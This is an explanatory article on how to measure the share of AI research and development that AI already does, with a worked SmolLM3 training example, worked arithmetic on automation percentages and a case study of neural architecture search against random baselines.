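# Measuring how much of AI research and development is already automated

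## What AI research and development consists of, and what automating it means

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making and improving AI systems. It includes deciding what to try, designing and coding it, running the experiments, analysing the results and explaining them to colleagues. Automating AI R&D means giving some of this work to AI, which can range from a researcher asking a chatbot for ideas to teams of agents carrying out whole projects. An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps with tools such as a code editor and a computer cluster. The leading companies are well past just asking chatbots for ideas. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025.

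Definitions of AI research and development differ in scope. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, counts only work that makes AI systems more capable, including designing and manufacturing better chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also counts research on safety and security. Under either definition, much of the daily work consists of experiments on models.

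### One change, from idea to finished run

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model reads text in small pieces called tokens and predicts the next one, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the prediction improves slightly. Repeating this trillions of times takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, or compute, which specialised chips called GPUs do in parallel. Teams often measure compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour.

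Big companies rarely publish the details of this process. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an exception. It gives a frank account of how Hugging Face, a company that releases open models and datasets, trained SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens. With 3 billion parameters, SmolLM3 is a small model by the standards of the leading laboratories.

One change the team considered was document masking, which prevents a model from drawing on text outside the current document. Training software feeds text to a model in sequences of fixed length, here about 4,000 tokens. Most documents are shorter than that, so the software packs several unrelated ones into one sequence. Without masking, a model predicting the next line of a Python script may draw on a granola recipe that precedes it. Other groups had already published the technique, and the team was interested because it had struggled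 to extend its previous model to long texts.

The team next ran a small-scale test, keeping a 1-billion-parameter model as a reference and changing one thing at a time, a kind of experiment that researchers call an ablation. The training software already supported masking, so the team only had to change one line in a configuration file from "false" to "true". Eight GPUs then ran for about a day and a half, or some 290 GPU-hours, roughly a thousandth of what the final run would take. The team compared the loss (a measure of prediction error) and the scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Apart from a small gain on one benchmark, the results did not change. The team still adopted masking, based on a judgement about what the model would need later. Masking speeds up training on long sequences, and it had done no harm on short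 ones.

The final run, on 384 GPUs, slowed down within hours because the shared storage could not comfortably hold 24 terabytes of data. Moving the data to each machine's own disks fixed part of the problem. The team traced the rest to the software that loads the data, then relaunched the run. At about a trillion tokens, the loss still looked normal, but the new model scored worse on benchmarks than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The code that splits the model across GPUs had a bug. It used the same random seed for each part, so the parts did not start out independent. Because the team had already tested nearly everything else, including masking, they found the bug within a day. The fix took a few lines, but they had to restart the run from the beginning, and it then took about 30 days.

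Toner and colleagues divide this work between two jobs. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide who gets the compute. Research engineers write the code, build the datasets, watch the runs and fix the bugs. A scientist would pick masking out of the literature and decide what to make of a tied result, while an engineer would write the configuration file and the data loader. The jobs overlap in practice, probably more so in small teams. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3 (pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text).

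The compute for SmolLM3's pretraining went to the following uses.

| Use | GPU-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 276,480 | 63.2% |
| Tests before the run | 69,120 | 15.8% |
| Tests during training | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 10.5% |

At companies with more to explore, the final training run accounts for a much smaller share of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The comparison with Hugging Face is loose, because its table covers the pretraining of a single model, while the company estimates cover all R&D compute and have wide error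 bars.

Researchers have to wait throughout the process. Each small test of SmolLM3 took a day and a half, and the final run took a month. When a machine failed, the team at first had to wait an hour and a half for data to copy to its replacement, so they began keeping a spare with the data already loaded. Denain and Wu add that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because some jobs fail and chips stand idle during debugging and between runs.

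### Where researchers' time goes

In 2024 David Owen of the research institute Epoch AI asked eight AI researchers and engineers to describe their working days. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes their work as a cycle in which they create a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it, analyse the results and start again. Studying other people's work and communicating go on alongside this cycle. An odd result halfway through an experiment, such as SmolLM3's disappointing scores, starts a smaller cycle of hypotheses and tests within the larger one.

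Six of the eight stressed how much planning matters, and one of them explained that a badly chosen topic hurts everything that follows. Yet their descriptions suggest that planning itself takes little time. All eight said that engineering and debugging take a great deal. One guessed that debugging took about 70% of coding time. Another had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single technique, and maintained a large spreadsheet just to schedule experiments. An agent that did all of the engineering but none of the planning would therefore take over most of the hours in these accounts but few of the important decisions.

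Owen asked the researchers to imagine an agent that could implement and run a well-defined experiment, and they disagreed about how much time it would save. One said it would automate 60% of their time, while another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". One reason the second researcher gave was that someone doing something for the first time learns from writing the code, and needs that knowledge later when the results look wrong. Three researchers also worried that agents would compete with experiments for compute.

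The forecasts in the interviews are now out of date. Only two of the eight interviewees expected agents to implement experiments from plain-language instructions within five years, and most of the others expected better assistants that would fully automate few tasks. The two were right about coding, and Anthropic's figure for May 2026 came less than two years later. The interviewees' account of the work is less dated, but it relies on eight people's estimates from memory rather than measured hours. Owen suggested screen recording as a next step. How researchers divide their time has presumably changed too. Chan and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the work, people will spend more of their time checking that it designed and ran the experiments correctly.

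### Four questions in one

"How much of AI R&D is automated?" can mean any of these:

- What can AI do in a test?
- What does AI do in practice?
- How much more do people get done with it?
- How much faster do AI systems improve?

Benchmarks measure what a system can do in a test. In a typical task, an agent receives a codebase and has to replace one component, retrain the model and report the score. Toner and colleagues regard such results as leading indicators, since a system has to be able to do a job before anyone can rely on it to do so. But test designers favour tasks that are easy to specify and grade. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which proposes a detailed task list for the field, contrasts fine-tuning a small, old model with coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion of success.

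Company records, such as the share of merged code that Claude wrote, show how AI is used in real work. But they lag behind events, and companies choose which ones to release.

Uplift is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, Kwa's economic models all put the uplift from coding agents above 2. The result depends heavily on that condition, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling. Still, in the same quarter, a company could have AI write 80% of its code, merge eight times as much code as before, and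 do a little over twice as much research.

Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period. The current example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. This figure is unrelated to the 80% of code. Outsiders cannot fully retrace the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

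The SmolLM3 example shows why the answers differ. If an agent had switched on document masking, it would have scored full marks on a test of that task and done 100% of the coding for the change, but it would have saved somebody only a few minutes. The GPUs would still have needed a day and a half to test the change and a month for the training run. If an agent had caught the random-seed bug before launch, the fix would also have been only a few lines long, but it would have saved the team a week.

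### Automated since when?

Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand. Now they write in languages that are easier for people to use, and a program called a compiler turns their code into machine instructions. Relative to the work of 1950, software had automated nearly all of the writing of machine instructions long before the first language model. Nobody includes this in an automation figure, although it was skilled work that a machine now does. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see today's AI tools similarly, as comparable to modern programming languages or to spreadsheets replacing paper.

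A hyperparameter sweep is closer to research. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. In a sweep, a script launches the same training run with several values, and the researcher keeps the one that works best. Hugging Face chose SmolLM3's learning rate this way. The script automates work that a person could do by hand, but it uses no AI other than the model being trained. Owen makes a similar point about AutoML, which automates well-defined steps such as choosing a model and tuning its settings. He attributes its success largely to methods older than neural networks.

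A claim that some share of AI R&D is "already automated" needs a starting date and a rule about which tools count as AI. Published figures often have imprecise starting dates. The Next Web compares Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output with 2024, while Kwa gives the comparison period as 2021 to 2024. The two match only if output per person was roughly flat in those years. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compares the pace of development with "a year ago", when Anthropic's engineers were already using Claude to write code.

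The date also determines which tasks are on the list. An employee of a leading AI company, who took part in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, was using AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. Such work raises the AI share of everything the company does today but replaces very little that people were doing before.

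### Why the figure matters

Forecasters want to know how much of AI R&D is automated because AI that speeds up the research could lead to better AI, which would speed it up again. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that this would end in an "intelligence explosion". Experts convened by Toner and colleagues broadly agreed that this is possible but disagreed about how likely it is, since progress could also stall on tasks that AI cannot do or on a shortage of compute. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. Companies have also tied safety commitments to measures of this acceleration. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is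 plausibly the cause. The company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold; Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Lawmakers have less information. The transparency laws in force in January 2026, when Toner and colleagues wrote, did not focus on automation of AI R&D. Chan and colleagues list decisions that would depend on data about it, including what companies must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement.

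## Choosing what the percentage is a percentage of

An automation share is the fraction of AI R&D that AI does. Readers can't interpret the number unless its publisher states what it counts (lines of code, hours or dollars) and how much of a job AI must do for the job to qualify. The share can vary widely depending on these choices. For example, a hypothetical team of ten used to need 400 hours for a week's work, and with AI it produces the same output in 210 hours.

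| Task type | Hours before AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 50 |
| Watching runs | 80 | 40 |
| Analysing results | 60 | 60 |
| Deciding what to do | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 400 | 210 |

AI now writes 90% of the team's code. It has displaced 190 of the 400 hours, or 47.5%. It leads one of the four task types (coding), or 25%, where "leads" means that AI completes most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. It does none of the four task types alone, or 0%. All four percentages are true, so a press release could use any of them.

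### Lines, tasks and hours

Lines of code are easy to count because companies already record every change to their software. A code share, such as Anthropic's 80%, measures who typed the code but leaves out all other work, which in the example took up half of the old week.

Wordy code inflates the share, but only modestly. In a METR trial in early 2025, according to Kwa, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 would cut Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output to about 4.4-fold, but would lower the invented team's 90% only to 83%. Code of little value is probably a bigger problem. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers whose code is 90% AI-written are less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce low-value code. Anthropic's *When AI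 builds itself* also calls the company's eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

A list of task types covers the whole job, including the decisions. Epoch AI lists more than sixty and rates the automation of each from AL0 (AI adds nothing) to AL5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). But the share depends on how the work is divided into tasks. If the invented team splits coding into experiment code, data pipelines and tests, and AI leads all three, then AI leads three of six task types and the share doubles to 50%. If the team splits deciding into three instead, the share drops to 17%. Economics has no standard way to divide work into tasks, as METR acknowledged in a May 2026 note on task substitution. Epoch AI splits a task if AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It also divides tasks that need research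 taste more finely, because people disagree about them. This adds entries for human judgement, which lowers an unweighted share as long as AI is worse at judgement.

Simply counting finished tasks instead of task types creates a different problem, because minor tasks count as much as important ones. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who uses Claude to write ten pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) in one day, of which nine are minor edits to documentation and one is a critical change to infrastructure.

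Human hours put every task on one scale. But measuring the hours AI saved means estimating how the same week would have gone without it, and people are bad at this. METR found in early 2025 that people overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. Asking a language model to estimate the hours doesn't fully solve the problem. Epoch AI did this for contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

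Tracking software can at least measure the hours people still work. Chan and colleagues point out that it would miss thinking done away from the computer and the mental effort of reviewing AI output. They add that hours also shift when a company changes its priorities. Counting people's hours also leaves out machine time, such as the month SmolLM3's final training run took.

### Tokens, dollars and results

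Token counts show how heavily people use agents, and for what. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. That is a fraction of the agents' work only. Human work can't be counted in tokens, so there is no total for all the work to divide by. Token counts also grow very fast. OpenAI reports that median use in its research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, which is surely more than research output grew.

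OpenAI also reported running time. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. Four agents that work on the same bug for two hours each add up to one agent-workday, whether or not they find it. Fortune (2026) nevertheless reported the figure as "more than three days of research output" per human day. The ratio puts agents at 76% of combined human and agent workdays, regardless of whether they finished anything.

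Spending has the advantage that both people and agents cost money. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported bills of up to $23,000 a day. So a few heavy users can inflate a company's total. Prices also distort the share. Suppose the invented team's 210 hours cost $100 each and its agents cost $9,000 a week. AI then accounts for 30% of the $30,000 total. If the price of tokens halves, AI's share falls to 18%, even though it does the same work. Chan and colleagues propose a broader ratio, compute as a share of all AI R&D spending.

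Most people want to know the value of the results, and researchers can measure it in a few cases. The Decoder describes a METR metric that expresses the cost of running agents, compute for experiments and human labour in one currency, then compares the improvement each budget buys. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where people spent about $2,500 for each one-percent speedup.

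Most research has no such way to score results. Even where it does, there is no obvious way to divide the credit between people and AI. If a person picks the right experiment and AI codes it, there would be no result without both, so each could be given 100% of the credit. A contribution's value also has little to do with its size. The fix for SmolLM3's random-seed bug, for example, took only a few lines of code.

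### Three traps

So far the invented team has produced its usual output in fewer hours. Suppose instead that it keeps working 400 hours and divides them among tasks as it always did. It now writes four times as much code and watches twice as many runs. Without AI, this output would take 800 + 160 + 60 + 60 = 1,080 hours, so AI has displaced 680 of 1,080 hours, or 63%. The tools are the same ones that displaced 47.5% before, and the percentage is higher only because the mix of work has shifted toward the tasks AI speeds up.

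METR's note distinguishes between old tasks, which people did before they had AI, and new tasks, which they choose once they have it. The team is 1.9 times as productive on its old tasks (400 ÷ 210) and 2.7 times as productive on its new ones (1,080 ÷ 400). METR shows that the gain in value should lie between the two. If the value of a week is a weighted product of the four kinds of work, with the old shares of hours as weights, value rises by a factor of 4^0.5 × 2^0.2, or about 2.3. The gap widens as AI gets faster. In METR's example, an engineer writes documents and pull requests, and AI makes the pull requests five times faster. The gain is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. All this assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose accordingly. METR concedes that they may not, and that the order could then reverse.

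It also isn't obvious which way the mix will move. Kwa models researchers who used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code. They might now spend 17% or 83% of their time coding, depending on how well extra code can replace other research work. A commenter on a Redwood Research post called fraction-of-work measures "relatively useless" because they ignore such changes. That seems too harsh if the publisher shows the result for both lists of tasks.

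Work that nobody would have done before causes a worse distortion. Suppose the team returns to its 210-hour week but adds some dashboards, which would have taken 400 hours to build by hand and take 10 with AI. Everything on the list would now take 800 hours by hand and takes 220 with AI. The displaced share jumps to 72.5%, although the only change is that the team works ten more hours and has some dashboards.

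Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, use "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick. They show that, with such tasks, a measure based on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor. One of the researchers started building personal apps when Claude became able to produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

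Such work makes up a fair part of reported figures. The 132 engineers and researchers Anthropic (2025) surveyed among its staff reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, and estimated that 27% of the Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. If both percentages refer to the same kind of unit, leaving out the new work lowers the 59% to about 51%. They may not, since the *Claude at Work Survey* asked what percentage of "your work" involved AI without defining the unit. Some of the new work was also useful. Engineers mentioned tests and documentation, which are easy to neglect when they are tedious. It therefore makes more sense to report new work separately than to leave it out.

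Tasks that AI takes over completely cause the opposite error. If AI learns to watch the team's runs without any help, the team's week shrinks to 170 hours, and AI has displaced 230 of the 400 hours on the old list, or 57.5%. But a survey of the team's current work would leave out watching runs, because nobody on the team does it any more. The other three task types used to take 320 hours and now take 170, so the survey would put the displaced share at 47%, slightly lower than before AI took over the task. The survey would also put the share of task types that AI does alone at 0%, as before, when on the old list it would be 25%.

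Chan and colleagues warn that researchers answering surveys may stop reporting the gain from automating a task once they no longer think of the task as part of their job. Something similar may be happening at OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents got better at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A list of human work drawn up today might leave out these office hours.

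The usual remedy is a task basket, a fixed and weighted list of tasks that evaluators rate again at each measurement. Watching runs, for example, would stay in the basket after people stopped doing it. Someone still has to check that AI took the task over, because some tasks may no longer be done at all. Epoch AI's example is writing a memo of key takeaways, which AI systems might not need if they have other ways to share results. A basket also becomes outdated, so new kinds of work need a separate list.

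### Choosing the weights

Weighting all four task types equally is also a choice, and not obviously a good one. Tasks could instead be weighted by the time they take, their cost, or how much they delay other work. The table applies each method to the team's original 210-hour week. For cost, it assumes that deciding requires senior people, who earn three times as much per hour as the others. For bottlenecks, it assumes that the team's leader attributes half of all delays to deciding, a fifth to watching runs, a fifth to analysing, and a tenth to coding.

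| Weights | Coding | Watching runs | Analysing | Deciding | Share that AI leads | Average cut in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 31% |
| Hours before AI | 50% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Hours with AI | 24% | 19% | 29% | 29% | 24% | 27% |
| Cost before AI | 38% | 15% | 12% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Bottlenecks | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 17.5% |

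The last column is the sum of each task's weight multiplied by the cut in hours for that task (75% for coding, 50% for watching runs, nothing for the rest).

The hours people worked before AI are the right base for measuring how much of the old work AI has taken over, if anyone recorded them at the time. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, considers measuring time shares after people adopt AI instead. In this example, that roughly halves the answer, because current hours give less weight to the tasks AI has sped up. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and here deciding rises from 15% of the week to 29% even though it takes the same amount of time.

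Cost weights suit questions about budgets. Economists use similar weights when they apply Hulten's theorem, which Cunningham and Whitfill discuss, to approximate the gain from cheaper tasks. They weight the fall in the logarithm of each task's cost by the amount originally spent on it. Bottleneck weights are better in principle for forecasting the pace of research, but they depend on someone's judgement, and bottlenecks change. If the team could make decisions instantly, compute would presumably become its bottleneck.

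### What an honest figure has to state

At a minimum, anyone who publishes an automation share should give:

- the unit, such as merged lines, task types or human hours
- the weights, including whether they date from before or after people adopted AI
- the degree of automation, from some use of AI to no human involvement
- the population, meaning whose work it covers
- the starting date, which settles what the old work was and which tools count as AI

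The degree of automation matters a great deal. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, people who used Claude in 59% of their work mostly said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it, and they varied in what they took "fully delegate" to mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it is also hard to say how much of a job AI did when a person spent hours gaining the context to give it instructions. For survey figures, Redwood Research also wants companies to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it.

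The choice of population can change the percentage even more. METR put the share of commits (saved code changes) on GitHub, a public code-hosting site, that Claude Code had written at about 4% in February 2026. Three months later, Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. The first figure counts commits and the second counts lines, but most of the difference surely comes from whose code was counted. Even within one company, the population needs to be defined. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects, while Anthropic averages its code output over everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months. Kwa notes that salespeople who took up coding would probably pull Anthropic's average down.

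For the invented team, a complete statement might read: "In March 2026 our ten researchers needed 47.5% fewer hours than in January 2025 to produce the same output, weighting tasks by their hours in January 2025, with people still involved in every type of task." The headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, is shorter and easier to read, but it contains only the degree and the company. Readers have to look elsewhere for the unit, the weights and the starting date.

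## Testing an automation claim: AutoML and neural architecture search

In 2016 two researchers at Google built a program that designed neural networks. A year later its successor beat the best published human designs on a major benchmark. Other researchers then checked how much of the improvement came from the program and concluded that people deserved most of the credit, although machines had seemed to have taken over one of the most skilled jobs in AI research.

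The program was an ambitious kind of AutoML (automated machine learning), software that chooses a model and its settings for a given dataset. The simplest kind is a hyperparameter sweep, like the one Hugging Face ran for SmolLM3's learning rate. A script can try every value of one setting, but ten settings with five values each give almost ten million combinations. Random search tries some of them at random and keeps the best. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) used a refinement called ASHA, which trains many candidates briefly, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats this until few are left.

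Neural architecture search does the same for the structure of a network, meaning its layers and the connections between them. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide it into three parts:

- the search space, which is the set of designs the program may choose from
- the search strategy, which determines what to try next
- the performance estimate, which predicts how good a design is, ideally without training it in full

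People usually define the search space, using what they know about good networks. Elsken and colleagues point out that this makes the search easier. But it also makes it harder to tell how much of the result is due to the search and how much to the people who defined the space.

### From 22,400 GPU-days to less than one

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) tested their program on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. A small neural network, the controller, produces a design one choice at a time. For each layer, it picks the number of filters (small grids of weights that slide over the image) from 24, 36, 48 and 64, and their height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7. It also picks which earlier layers feed into the new one. Software then builds the network, trains it for 50 passes over 45,000 images and measures its accuracy on 5,000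 others.

The controller learns from this accuracy by reinforcement learning. The reward is the accuracy cubed, and each update shifts the controller's parameters in proportion to the reward minus a moving average of earlier results. This makes the choices behind a better-than-usual network more likely and those behind a worse one less likely. Each layer has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible settings, so a 15-layer network has about 10^27 variants before counting the connections, and the controller tried 12,800 designs.

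The best 15-layer network the search found had an error rate of 5.50%. Zoph and Le then allowed two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at positions they had fixed themselves, and the search found a 39-layer network with an error rate of 4.47%. Finally, they added 40 filters to every layer. That cut the error rate to 3.65%, just below the 3.74% of the best human design of a similar type, which the network would not have beaten without the extra filters. They wrote that their method can design a network that "rivals the best human-invented architecture", which is fair, although people designed part of this network too.

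The search also took a lot of compute. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) puts the figure at 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, though a later survey, also called *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives two weeks. The 28-day figure is more GPU-hours than Hugging Face used for all of SmolLM3's pretraining, but on much slower chips.

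To reduce the computation needed, Zoph and colleagues had the controller design only a small building block, called a cell. They stacked copies of the cell in a layout they had chosen by hand. Each cell has five parts, and for each part the controller picks two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. The controller chose from 13 operations that human designers already used often. The search ran on 500 GPUs for four days, and the resulting network, NASNet, reached an error rate of 2.40% on CIFAR-10. The previous record, set by a human-designed network, was 2.56%.

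Both of those networks were trained with cutout, a human-invented technique that blanks out part of each training image. Without it, the human design had a slightly lower error, 2.86% against NASNet's 2.97%. Cutout reduced NASNet's error by 0.57 percentage points, more than NASNet's 0.16-point lead over the human design when both used cutout.

Zoph and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the accuracy of their model, NASNet, "exceeds all human-designed models". On ImageNet, a much larger set of images, NASNet classified 82.7% of the images correctly. This was 1.2 points more than the best published human design, but an unpublished human design had reached the same accuracy. NASNet needed only a little over half as much arithmetic as the unpublished design.

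Most of the remaining computation went into training every candidate from scratch. ENAS, a method from 2018, instead trains one large network that contains all the candidates. Each candidate is a route through this network and uses its weights, a technique called weight sharing. An ENAS search took half a GPU-day. DARTS, another weight-sharing method, runs all the available operations at each position at once and blends their outputs. It adjusts the blend by gradient descent, which also trains the weights, then keeps the operation with the largest share at each position.

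### Random designs from the same space

A search strategy should beat picking designs at random. The original ENAS and DARTS papers made this comparison, but with too few random designs to be a strong test. On CIFAR-10, the ENAS paper used a single random design and the DARTS paper used the best of 24. Li and Talwalkar gave random search roughly as much compute as DARTS, enough to try more than 700 designs with ASHA. They also combined random search with weight sharing, training the shared weights on random designs and then using them to pick the best of several thousand others.

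| Method | Error on CIFAR-10 | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | 3.65% | 22,400 |
| NASNet, small version | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| ENAS | 2.89% | 0.5 |
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | 5 |
| DARTS, Li and Talwalkar's run | 2.78% | 10 |
| Random search with ASHA | 3.03% | 9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 9.7 |

The top rows are only roughly comparable, because the networks differ in size and training, and the ENAS compute figure covers a single search. The last three rows can be compared fairly. DARTS beat random search with weight sharing by 0.07 points, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their random search, the error averaged 2.92% over six runs, so DARTS is probably slightly better.

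On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, the random method did better than DARTS in one run, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 55.5 against 55.7, but a second run got 56.5. A human design had already reached 54.4. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent papers on new search methods from leading conferences and found that none came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

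Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used an even weaker baseline, a single design picked at random with no search. They ran ENAS, DARTS and a third method, NAO, ten times each, and trained the designs these methods found in the same way as the random ones. On text, the average random design beat DARTS and NAO and came close to ENAS. On images, the three methods were ahead by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. Yu and colleagues describe this as similar to random, though by their own significance tests the gains of ENAS and NAO on images look real.

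Either nearly all the designs in these spaces were good, or the searches were missing the best ones. To find out which, Yu and colleagues used a public collection of 423,624 small networks whose accuracy other researchers had already measured. The best network in the collection has an accuracy of 95.06%. They ran each of the three search methods ten times, and the best network that any of them found had an accuracy of 93.33% and ranked 19,552nd.

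The cause was weight sharing. Yu and colleagues compared the ranking of designs under shared weights with their true ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.195 for the image networks and −0.004 for the text networks, so the searches were learning from nearly meaningless scores. When the searches used the true accuracies instead, the chance of beating random search on the same budget rose from 7% to 90% for ENAS and from 62% to 92% for NAO. Search strategies can therefore work if the performance estimates are good, but here good estimates were available only because somebody had already trained all the networks. A later appraisal, *To Share or Not To Share* (2020), found that weight sharing helped inconsistently. In one search space, it had a 61% chance of beating random search in the same amount of time.

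### Where the accuracy came from

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, separated the contribution of the search from that of the people around it. They took eight search methods and five image datasets. For each pair they trained eight designs that the method had found and eight random designs from the same space, all with the method's own training recipe. Their measure was the relative improvement,

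RI = 100 × (accuracy of searched designs − accuracy of random designs) / accuracy of random designs.

In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the search did worse than choosing designs at random. Only one method, PDARTS, beat random choice on all five datasets, by 0.2% to 1.2%.

The training recipe made a much bigger difference than the search. Yang and colleagues took random designs from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 with recipes from plain to elaborate. The most elaborate one added cutout and several other tricks, longer training and wider layers. It raised accuracy by more than three percentage points over the plain one, whereas the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69. With the best recipe, the best of eight random designs came within a quarter of a point of the record.

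Searching that space could improve accuracy only slightly. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from it, and their accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a range of 96.18% to 97.56%. The best design was therefore only about half a point above the average. When they replaced the set of operations with a deliberately poor one, accuracy fell by 0.18 points. The number of cells, which people choose, had a larger effect. Changing only the random seed moved a network's accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to change the rankings.

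So on CIFAR-10 people contributed more than three points through the recipe, and the search contributed at most 0.69. The search space's contribution is harder to measure, because there is no neutral space to compare it with. But the space clearly contains a great deal of human knowledge, since even the worst of 214 random networks from it reaches 96% accuracy.

These experiments covered methods that need little compute, most of which used weight sharing, on small datasets where accuracy was already near its limit, so they don't show that the searches using much more compute achieved nothing. Zoph and Le had reported that their method beat random search, and in the NASNet space reinforcement learning found a design more than one point better than random search did with the same number of tries. However, Zoph and colleagues measured that lead after only 20 passes over the training data, and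 Li and Talwalkar found that rankings can still change after 100.

No human designer would have trained 12,800 networks to choose the filter sizes of a single network, so most of what the program did was work that people would not have done themselves. It therefore replaced far fewer hours of human work than one would guess from the number of experiments.

### What stayed in use

Whoever deserves the credit, the searches did find good networks. They were especially good at finding networks that reached high accuracy with little computation. The version of NASNet for mobile devices classified 74.0% of ImageNet correctly, against 70.6% for MobileNet, a human design that needs about the same amount of arithmetic. On CIFAR-10, a method called ProxylessNAS reached an error rate of 2.08%, against 2.31% for the best human design in Li and Talwalkar's comparison, with a network less than a quarter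 the size. Li and Talwalkar could not tell whether the method's search space, its search strategy or its way of estimating performance was responsible for the result.

The number of arithmetic operations in a network is a poor guide to its speed. According to *Automated Deep Learning* (2021), networks from NASNet-like spaces run slowly because they have so many internal connections. Hardware-aware search addresses this by including speed in the score. Google's MnasNet, for example, measured how long each candidate took to run on an actual phone. EfficientNet, a widely used family of image models that Google released in 2019, began with a small network from a similar search, which its designers enlarged using their own scaling rule. This division of labour seems sensible, since people have little intuition for how fast a particular chip will run a particular layer.

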